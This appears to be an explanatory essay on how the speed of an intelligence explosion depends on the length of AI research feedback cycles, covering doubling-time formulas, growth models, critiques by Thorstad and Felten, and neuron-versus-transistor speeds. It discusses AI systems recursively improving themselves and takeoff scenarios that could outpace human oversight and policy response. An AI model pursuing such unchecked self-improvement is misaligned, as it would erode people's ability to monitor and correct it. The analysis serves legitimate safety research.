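# How the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on the timescale of its feedback loop

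## What an intelligence explosion is and what its feedback loop consists of

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Each new system does that work better or faster than the one before it, which speeds up the development of the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. They judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on how much of its research and development work AI systems carried out with only broad human oversight. The share rose from 1% in March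 2026 to 26% by August.

How long an intelligence explosion would last depends partly on the size of the improvement in each round and partly on how long each round takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of a round a neglected parameter, and the original argument for an explosion leaves it out.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

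Taken literally, Good's argument covers only one round, in which a machine designs a better machine. An explosion requires the better machine to design a still better one, and so on. Ord points out that this repetition is only implicit in the famous passage, but Good plainly had it in mind, having predicted elsewhere in the paper that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. The passage also does not specify how long each round takes, and the argument would be the same whether a round took an afternoon or a generation.

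Good had considered both kinds in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good's main hope for explosive progress was specially bred men and women, who might even find the way past it. A breeding programme takes about two decades to produce each new set of researchers.

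### The four steps of a round

In the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, better AI does work that leads to still better AI. Each round has four steps: AI systems do research, developers or machines build the improvement that the research found, the developer puts the improved system to work, and that system does better research, which starts the next round.

The steps of the loop take different amounts of time. Research involves thinking and writing code, which faster computers speed up, and waiting for experiments to finish. Building is often the slowest step. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) puts the time to train a leading new AI model at about three months. A new chip technology takes many months longer, since manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then produce a stock of chips, and a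 new factory takes years. A developer can put improved software to work in its own research almost instantly, but chips have to reach data centres in large numbers before they make much difference. The last step adds no delay of its own because it is the research step again, with better researchers, and it may go faster than before.

Ord compares such a loop to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. With 30 metres between the two, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and listeners hear a smooth rise. In AI, each step may last months or years, and a smooth curve can then be a poor description of what happens.

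Four routes for the loop recur in the literature, and Forethought distinguishes the first three of them:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yield better AI on the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing processes, which yield more computing power per chip.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.
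- In the human-augmentation loop, people who have become more capable through technology develop better ways of augmenting people, or better AI.

The last is an old idea too. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that people with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

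A single route can contain loops of very different lengths. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months to design. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. Ord, who gives these examples, warns that the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed.

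### Generation time, gain per cycle and doubling time

The time it takes to go once round a loop is its *generation time*. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it is the average time from a parent to its offspring, from one infection to the next, or from one fission to the next. The *gain per cycle* is the factor by which capability or efficiency rises in one round. The *doubling time*, the time in which the quantity doubles, mixes the two. If *T* is the generation time and *g* the gain per cycle, the doubling time *D* is

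*D* = *T* / log₂ *g*

where log₂ *g* is the number of doublings in one round. A loop that doubles its output in one second therefore has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two.

A loop with a small gain per round can outpace one with a much larger gain if its rounds are short enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one loop doubles the efficiency of AI every three months and another multiplies it by 16 every three years. In three years, the short loop completes twelve rounds and multiplies efficiency by 2¹², or 4,096, while the long loop completes one round and multiplies it by 16. The long loop would have to multiply efficiency by 4,096 in each round to keep up.

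| Generation time | Gain per cycle | Doubling time | Total gain after 18 months | Total gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3 months | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 years | 16 | 9 months | none yet | 16 |
| 3 years | 4,096 | 3 months | none yet | 4,096 |

The top and bottom rows have the same doubling time and reach the same level, but in one a somewhat better system appears every three months, while in the other nothing changes for three years and then all the improvement arrives at once. The generation time also affects whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that growth in discrete rounds can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gains.

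The usual unit for the gain per cycle is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. As Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), better software lowers the computing power that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method cuts the need to a tenth, a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations achieves what 10²⁷ would have achieved before, so its effective compute is 10²⁷. The measure is useful because it puts software and chips on one scale, so ten times the efficiency counts for as much as ten times the hardware.

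Ho's best guess is that software efficiency in training has been rising about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. By the formula, tenfold a year is a doubling time of a little over three and a half months, and the 80% range corresponds to doubling times from about two months to a year. These figures don't determine the generation time, because the same trend could come from many quick rounds with small gains or a few slow rounds with large ones.

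Forethought puts the theoretical limit on the pace of progress at about a hundred times the recent rate, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. If every round of the feedback loop required a three-month training run, each run would have to deliver about 90 doublings, a factor of about 10²⁷. Forethought also estimates that software can improve by a total factor of only about 10¹², so software alone could not reach that pace unless rounds became much shorter than they are now.

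Effective compute, which multiplies hardware by software efficiency, is an imperfect measure of gain because it assumes that a software improvement helps equally at every scale, and it may not. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. A more basic problem is that gains in efficiency are not gains in intelligence. As Ord notes, a model in which only efficiency grows describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and an unlimited amount of today's AI labour might still do badly at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

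Even with a direct measure of ability, the gain per cycle would depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The generation time doesn't depend on the choice of scale because it is measured in calendar time.

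### Hard and soft takeoff

Writers on AI risk call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a *takeoff*, and they classify takeoffs mainly by duration. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about takeoff took place, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a related site, the two differ only in how fast the process reaches its limits.

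Sources define these labels differently, so it is safer to state the duration. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a middle category, a "moderate" takeoff of months or years. An explosion that lasted six months would therefore be hard by the wiki's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

People often justify expecting a hard or soft takeoff with claims about how long each round of the feedback loop takes. The LessWrong entry gives two reasons to expect a soft takeoff: learning might demand too much of the available hardware, or the AI might depend on feedback from the physical world, which arrives only in real time. Ajeya Cotra draws a similar line in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, automating AI research is enough to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, through software alone. On the slow view, the loop still accelerates,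 but only after machines also take over the physical work behind AI, so the transformation takes years. The two views disagree largely about which loop can sustain an explosion, more than about whether one will happen.

The expectation of a hard takeoff rests on a claim about the speed of thought. Yudkowsky argues in his MIRI essay that once smarter-than-human minds do the work, technological progress moves from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors, the switches in a computer chip. Good had already expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron. If research consisted only of thinking, the inference from faster components to faster progress would be strong.

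But thinking is only part of a round. If a round consists of two months of thought and three months of training, speeding up the thought a millionfold still leaves a round of three months, which is less than a twofold improvement. The claim about transistors therefore covers only one part of the research step. It applies to a whole round only if the other parts shrink too, either because AI finds ways to shorten them, as Forethought thinks possible, or because developers find improvements that don't require them.

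### Why the duration matters

The length of an intelligence explosion determines how long people have to notice it and respond. Even a modest version would strain them. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up with no runaway growth. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, but companies, safety researchers and governments would have only a year to respond to it. A lead of a few months over a rival would also mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

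Chan and colleagues expect the most trouble where dangers and defences move at different speeds. In computer security the two might keep pace, since AI can speed up defence as well as attack. Defence might fall behind in biology because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. People might have more time to prepare if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields well before it does so in general, which would serve as a warning, or if it speeds up safety research. Still, Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to move faster than ordinary policymaking, and they want governments to prepare their responses beforehand.

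The size of each step matters as well as the total duration. Twelve successive doublings give people eleven intermediate systems to study, which they would not have if the same 4,096-fold improvement came in a single jump. Ord counts larger jumps between releases among the dangers of letting AI improve AI, since they would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their current generation times.

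## How the length of a cycle and the gain per cycle set the speed of growth

The doubling-time formula applies to a loop whose gain per cycle and generation time stay constant, which makes its growth exponential. The growth rate rises only if the gain per cycle rises or the generation time falls. Most published models of an intelligence explosion combine the two into a single rate of improvement. This is harmless for many purposes, but it can give the wrong answer about whether growth could reach infinity.

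### The usual model

The usual model makes the rate of improvement a power of the present level. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software,

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*m*

The constant *k* sets the pace of growth, and the exponent *m* sets the shape of the curve. When *m* is 0, efficiency rises by the same amount every month. When *m* is 1, it rises by the same percentage every month, which is exponential growth. When *m* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, with *m* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting level of 1, efficiency reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, 1,000 after 0.999 units and infinity after 1 unit.

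Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *singular*. Few if any people who use these models expect an infinite quantity of anything. Ord explains that they expect the hyperbola to fit for a while and then fail as efficiency nears some limit. Because a hyperbola rises so steeply, it could describe progress over many orders of magnitude even if it fit for only a short time.

In most recent versions the exponent comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

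d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate by about 16% unless more researchers join. A research staff of fixed size therefore produces ever slower percentage growth, and Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to the growing population that works on it.

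AI changes this because the researchers can be software. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

This is the usual model with *m* = 1 + λ − β. While computing power stays constant, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises when λ exceeds β, because the extra labour more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and it doubles with every 1/(λ − β) doublings of efficiency.

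It can take many doublings of efficiency for the pace to double. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a version of the model in which research also needs a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. Adding labour then has less effect, because labour is only part of the research input. The median assumptions are a λ of 0.6, which this correction halves to 0.3, and a β of 0.25. The difference is 0.05, so the pace doubles only after 20 doublings of efficiency, a factor of about a million. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. Efficiency in the model still reaches infinity in a finite time, because an endless series of such doublings would last only about 29 times as long as the first.

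Forethought summarizes the balance between the two effects with the returns to research, *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It equals λ/β, again with λ corrected for experiments, so the same assumptions give an *r* of 1.2 and an *m* of 1.05. The two numbers are easy to confuse, because progress accelerates when either exceeds 1 and because Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *m*. However, *r* doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ and β were both twice as large, *r* would still be 1.2, but the pace would double after 10 doublings of output instead of 20.

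A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the same threshold without equations. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

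Growth need not follow the same power law throughout. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) restate the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They add up all the effects of better algorithms on the discovery of further algorithms, both the direct effect of having used up the easier ideas and the indirect effect of more capable AI doing the research. Progress accelerates when the sum exceeds 1, which in Jones's equation is the same as λ exceeding β. They also let the elasticities change, so progress might accelerate for a time and then slow down because the AI researchers run short of experiments, data or human judgement.

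### Growth between exponential and singular

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Ord published in August 2026, asks how much of this depends on the choice of a power law. Let the rate of improvement be any function *f*(*A*) of the present level. A small gain then takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the rate at that level. Adding up these times, from the starting level upwards without end, gives the time to infinity:

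∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*)

Growth is singular if the total time is finite, which Ord calls the *blow-up condition*. The rate must also stay above zero at every level, or progress would stall. When the rate is *A*^*m* and the starting level is 1, the total time is 1/(*m* − 1) for any *m* above 1, which is one unit of time for *m* = 2 and 20 units for *m* = 1.05. When *m* = 1, growth is exponential and the total time is infinite.

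No power law gives growth between exponential and singular, but other functions do. If the rate is *A* × log *A*, growth is faster than any exponential, because the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the level is still finite on every date. Exponential growth takes the same time for each order of magnitude, whereas under *A* × log *A*, efficiency takes as long to climb from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth, because the number of orders of magnitude grows exponentially.

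Even faster growth can fall short of a singularity. A rate of *A* × log *A* × log(log *A*) gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm in the product adds another exponential. Raising the last factor to any power greater than 1 produces a singularity.

Ord says *A* × log *A* would be plausible if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each benefited a little from the others' work, so that individual output rose with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier proposed the same form, which he thought more plausible than a higher power because it does not reach infinity in a finite time. In the continuous model, though, the range of such functions is narrow, and a little duplication of effort or depletion of ideas would push growth outside it. Ord would have treated the possibility as a footnote if research cycles took no time.

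### Cycles that take time

A differential equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research as soon as it appears. In a real loop, an improvement has no effect until the round ends. If one round adds a finite amount *f*(*A*) to the level *A*, then the level is still finite after *n* rounds. As long as the generation time is fixed, this is true however steep *f* is.

Suppose each cycle adds the square of the present level of efficiency, starting from 1. Efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five cycles, 3,263,442. The continuous model with the same rule reaches infinity after one cycle length, when the loop has reached only 2. A fixed cycle length therefore rules out a singularity but not a very large rise. If a cycle took three months, efficiency would be more than three million times higher after fifteen months and more than ten trillion times higher after eighteen.

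An exponent of 2 is an extreme case. In the Jones-type model, it requires λ to be 1 and β to be 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate one another's work and further percentage gains never get harder to find. With an exponent of 1.05, a gain per cycle that began as a factor of 2 would reach a factor of 3 only after efficiency had risen a millionfold.

Continuous models also hide how strongly the speed of growth depends on the generation time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, so the output took about 1,155 generations to double. Because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, this took two minutes, which was slow enough for the team to control the reactor. With the same multiplication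 factor but no delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

To allow for such differences, Ord gives every cycle its own generation time. The level jumps at the end of each cycle and stays flat in between. Ord then proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

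If the generation times add up to an infinite total, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains add up to a finite total, the level can never rise by more than that total, however many cycles there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many cycles finish by some finite date, and the level passes every finite number before then.

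The first condition, which Ord names after Zeno's paradoxes of motion, is that the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the cycles to add up to a finite time. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time, while cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model has the second pattern, because each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. The second condition is much easier to meet, since the gain per cycle can even shrink, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast.

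Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two imaginary loops. In one loop, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* as long as the first and multiplies the level *A* by 2^*A*. The gains are enormous, but growth isn't singular because the times add up to infinity. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/*n* to the level. Growth is singular because the times have a finite sum, while the gains add up to infinity.

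Whether one of these loops has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows in the near future. Suppose both start at a level of 1 with a first cycle of one month. The loop without a singularity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four cycles, in just over two months. The loop with a singularity takes more than 13 months and a million cycles to reach about 15, and it reaches infinity only after 100 months.

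When cycles take time, Ord considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the default. A falling doubling time doesn't show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because ever larger gains per cycle can push the doubling time towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth also can't be singular in a continuous equation with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, so the result doesn't depend on sudden jumps.

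### When the generation time reaches a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero, since every kind of loop probably contains some step that takes a minimum amount of time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth depends on the gain per cycle. It is linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount and exponential if each cycle adds a fixed percentage.

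Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and divides the resulting explosion into phases. Before it begins, efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth is super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains shrink as efficiency nears a ceiling.

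To see how much each phase contributes, suppose that the first cycle takes 100 days and each later cycle takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of 10 days. Efficiency doubles in every cycle.

| Cycles completed | Length of the latest cycle (days) | Days since the start | Efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 5 | 41 | 336 | 32 |
| 11 | 11 | 457 | 2,048 |
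| 15 | 10 | 497 | 32,768 |
| 40 | 10 | 747 | about 10¹² |

Without the floor, the cycles would add up to 500 days and efficiency would be infinite on day 500, but the floor limits it to 32,768 times its starting level by then. Growth is super-exponential for the first 11 cycles, or about 457 days, and after that efficiency doubles every 10 days. If the total room for improvement were a factor of 10¹², which is within Forethought's range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ for software, efficiency would reach that limit around day 747. Of the 40 doublings, 11 would come in the super-exponential phase and 29 at a constant rate over the next 290 days. The last doublings would probably take longer, because gains would shrink near the limit.

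In this example, the total duration depends more on the floor on cycle length than on how quickly the cycles shrink. If they shrank by 40% each time instead of 20%, the rise to 10¹² would take about 581 days instead of 747. If the floor were 30 days instead of 10, it would take about 1,389 days.

The ceiling might be much lower than the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks could achieve, or a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. A ceiling can also end the acceleration long before progress stops. In Forethought's model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows over the remaining five sixths. The shrinking gains end the acceleration in this model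 even without a floor on the generation time.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that all such models assume too much growth. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies used far more labour and capital. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. Even a slow decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles.

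The Jones-type model already includes this effect, as β. The question is whether β is larger than λ, and a fall in research productivity doesn't settle that. Chip improvements, for example, became much harder to find between 1971 and 2014. But if capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, so *r* was about 5 by this rough count, which leaves out the extra capital. If research effort had grown as fast as chip capacity, it would have been more than enough to sustain that pace.

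In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied more generally that growth can be hyperbolic even when returns to research diminish strongly. Thorstad answered that the paper doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive, since a strong enough growth assumption can always overcome them. They are one of five reasons for doubt, and Thorstad objects that nobody has given a positive argument strong enough to outweigh all five. Sevilla then cited standard models of economic growth, which predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most of the work in the economy and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that the paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one.

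Thorstad's criticism of some of the older models is well founded. The first version of the paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), examines a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a system's rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty falls in proportion to it, so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the square of its present level. Bostrom supports the falling difficulty by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort rose about eighteenfold. The history of chips therefore doesn't support an exponent as high as 2.

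Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is a good argument for a minimum cycle length, as in the example, where a cycle of 100 days can't shrink below 10. It counts against singular growth, but much less against a large and rapid rise. Thorstad also considers exponential growth too slow for an intelligence explosion in many cases, because a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. With a doubling time of 10 days, the same rise takes 100 days.

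### Chess and the choice of measure

In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten raised a different doubt in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than thirty years the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its skill as a designer. Felten modelled this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of the machine's current intelligence. Intelligence then grows with time *T* like *T* × log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth.

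Some readers objected that Elo is logarithmic, so the same record is exponential on another scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted this but still preferred Elo as the more natural measure of skill. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes that each span 200 points.

Even if Elo is the right measure of chess skill, Felten's conclusion requires a further assumption about how a machine's design skill improves the next machine. Suppose design skill rises only with the logarithm of efficiency, *A*. If each unit of skill adds a fixed amount to efficiency every month, the rate of improvement is proportional to log *A*, and growth is nearly linear, as Felten found. If each unit adds a fixed percentage, the rate is proportional to *A* × log *A*, and growth is doubly exponential. Chess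 can't show which assumption is right, because chess programs don't design their successors. The efficiency of AI software has multiplied year after year, which fits a fixed percentage better, although a growing number of researchers contributed to that.

Whether growth is singular does not depend on the choice between a measure and its logarithm, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord proves that the blow-up condition gives the same result on both scales, and the theorem about cycles does too. The scale does affect whether growth is super-exponential, because the logarithm of a doubly exponential quantity grows only exponentially.

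The choice of measure also matters when one measure has an upper limit and the other has none. Felten replied to one commenter that many tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. But engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which goes to infinity as the error rate falls to zero. That measure could reach infinity on a finite date just because the system stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long people need to do them. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning or invention.

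Chess has a limit of this sort. Felten cited research that put the rating of perfect play at about 3,600, when the best programs were rated roughly 3,400 to 3,500. He expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale. Such a plateau would show that chess was running out of room for improvement, which is weak evidence about a field as broad as AI research.

### What measurements can settle

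Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the rate of improvement at every level up to infinity, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth over one stretch. Suppose that AI efficiency rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, efficiency would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is super-exponential but finite on every date. This differs from the usual model, in which a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity.

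Thorstad uses a similar argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing, whose design ability was perhaps only somewhat greater than the average person's, helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this single observation comes from the very beginning of a field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show what happens after many cycles. The reply is sound, but it applies to pessimistic evidence too. Falling productivity in past research is also evidence from a limited range, so by Ord's argument it can't rule out an explosion.

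Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. The effect has been growing lately, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon, but they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

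When λ is close to β, a small error in either can reverse the prediction. Forethought's median assumptions put λ only 0.05 above β, so if λ is overestimated by 0.06, growth would slow down rather than accelerate. Ord therefore treats measured returns as limited evidence and recommends also looking at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Estimating the fall in generation time requires knowing how long each step of a cycle takes and which steps faster or more numerous AI researchers could shorten.

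## How much faster electronics is than neurons, and what that does to research time

Electronic parts run millions of times as fast as neurons, but AI doesn't yet think that much faster than people. The leading models of late 2026 write only 20 to 27 times as fast as a good typist, mainly because a computer needs millions of clock cycles to produce each word.

### Neurons and transistors

The usual figures come from a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion clock cycles a second, which is ten million times as many. Signals travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, at 120 metres per second or less. Light travels 2.5 million times as fast, although signals in cables reach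 only about two thirds of its speed.

How much faster electronics is than neurons depends on which parts one compares. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used an average of about 100 signals a second at each synapse, the junction between two neurons. Processors run at a few gigahertz, or a few billion clock cycles a second, because each cycle has to last long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors. Single transistors are much faster than this, and the fastest circuits switch in under two trillionths of a second.

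Signal speed also limits how large a thinking system can be. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be only about 60 centimetres across, whereas Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. The limit is much tighter within a single clock cycle, because light travels only 15 centimetres per cycle at 2 gigahertz, too short a distance for chips at opposite ends of a rack to exchange a signal.

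### From fast parts to fast thought

The argument that faster components would produce faster thought relies on *serial speed*, the speed of a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, can take at most about a hundred steps in a row. Neuroscientists call this the "hundred-step rule". The brain works within this limit by doing many things at once. Bostrom adds that many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, so a digital mind that combined the brain's pattern-matching with fast serial processing could do many tasks far more efficiently. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon make a similar argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), but note that the speed of thought also depends on how efficient the algorithms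 are.

Yudkowsky connects serial speed with the history of technology because inventions come in sequence. Nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. People talking without a pause for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, would have made about 10¹² statements. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in one day. Each step is trivial compared with a statement, but the difference in speed explains why people expect fast machines to get through centuries of invention quickly.

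The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain that runs as software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's description of one. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The conversion is simple division:

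| Speed-up | Outside time for one year of thought | Thought in one outside day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about five weeks | 10 days |
| 50 | about a week | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 2,700 years |

Even for an emulation, the clock ratio is only an upper limit on the speedup. If the computer needed 10,000 clock cycles to simulate one firing of a neuron, a ten-million-fold advantage in clock rate would shrink to a thousandfold. Yudkowsky expects very fast thinking to arrive at some stage, but wrote in 2013 that faster hardware would probably not be a main driver of an intelligence explosion. New chip factories had barely raised the serial speed of processors since 2004. Better algorithms, which need fewer steps for each thought, seemed a more likely source of speed.

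### Why the clock ratio is not the thinking ratio

A brain and a chip are much closer in total computation than their clock rates suggest, because the brain's synapses all work at once, even though its parts are millions of times slower. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. An estimate based on the retina gave 10¹⁴. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on LessWrong, uses a figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain, which is about the capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The brain runs on 20 watts and the chip on 700.

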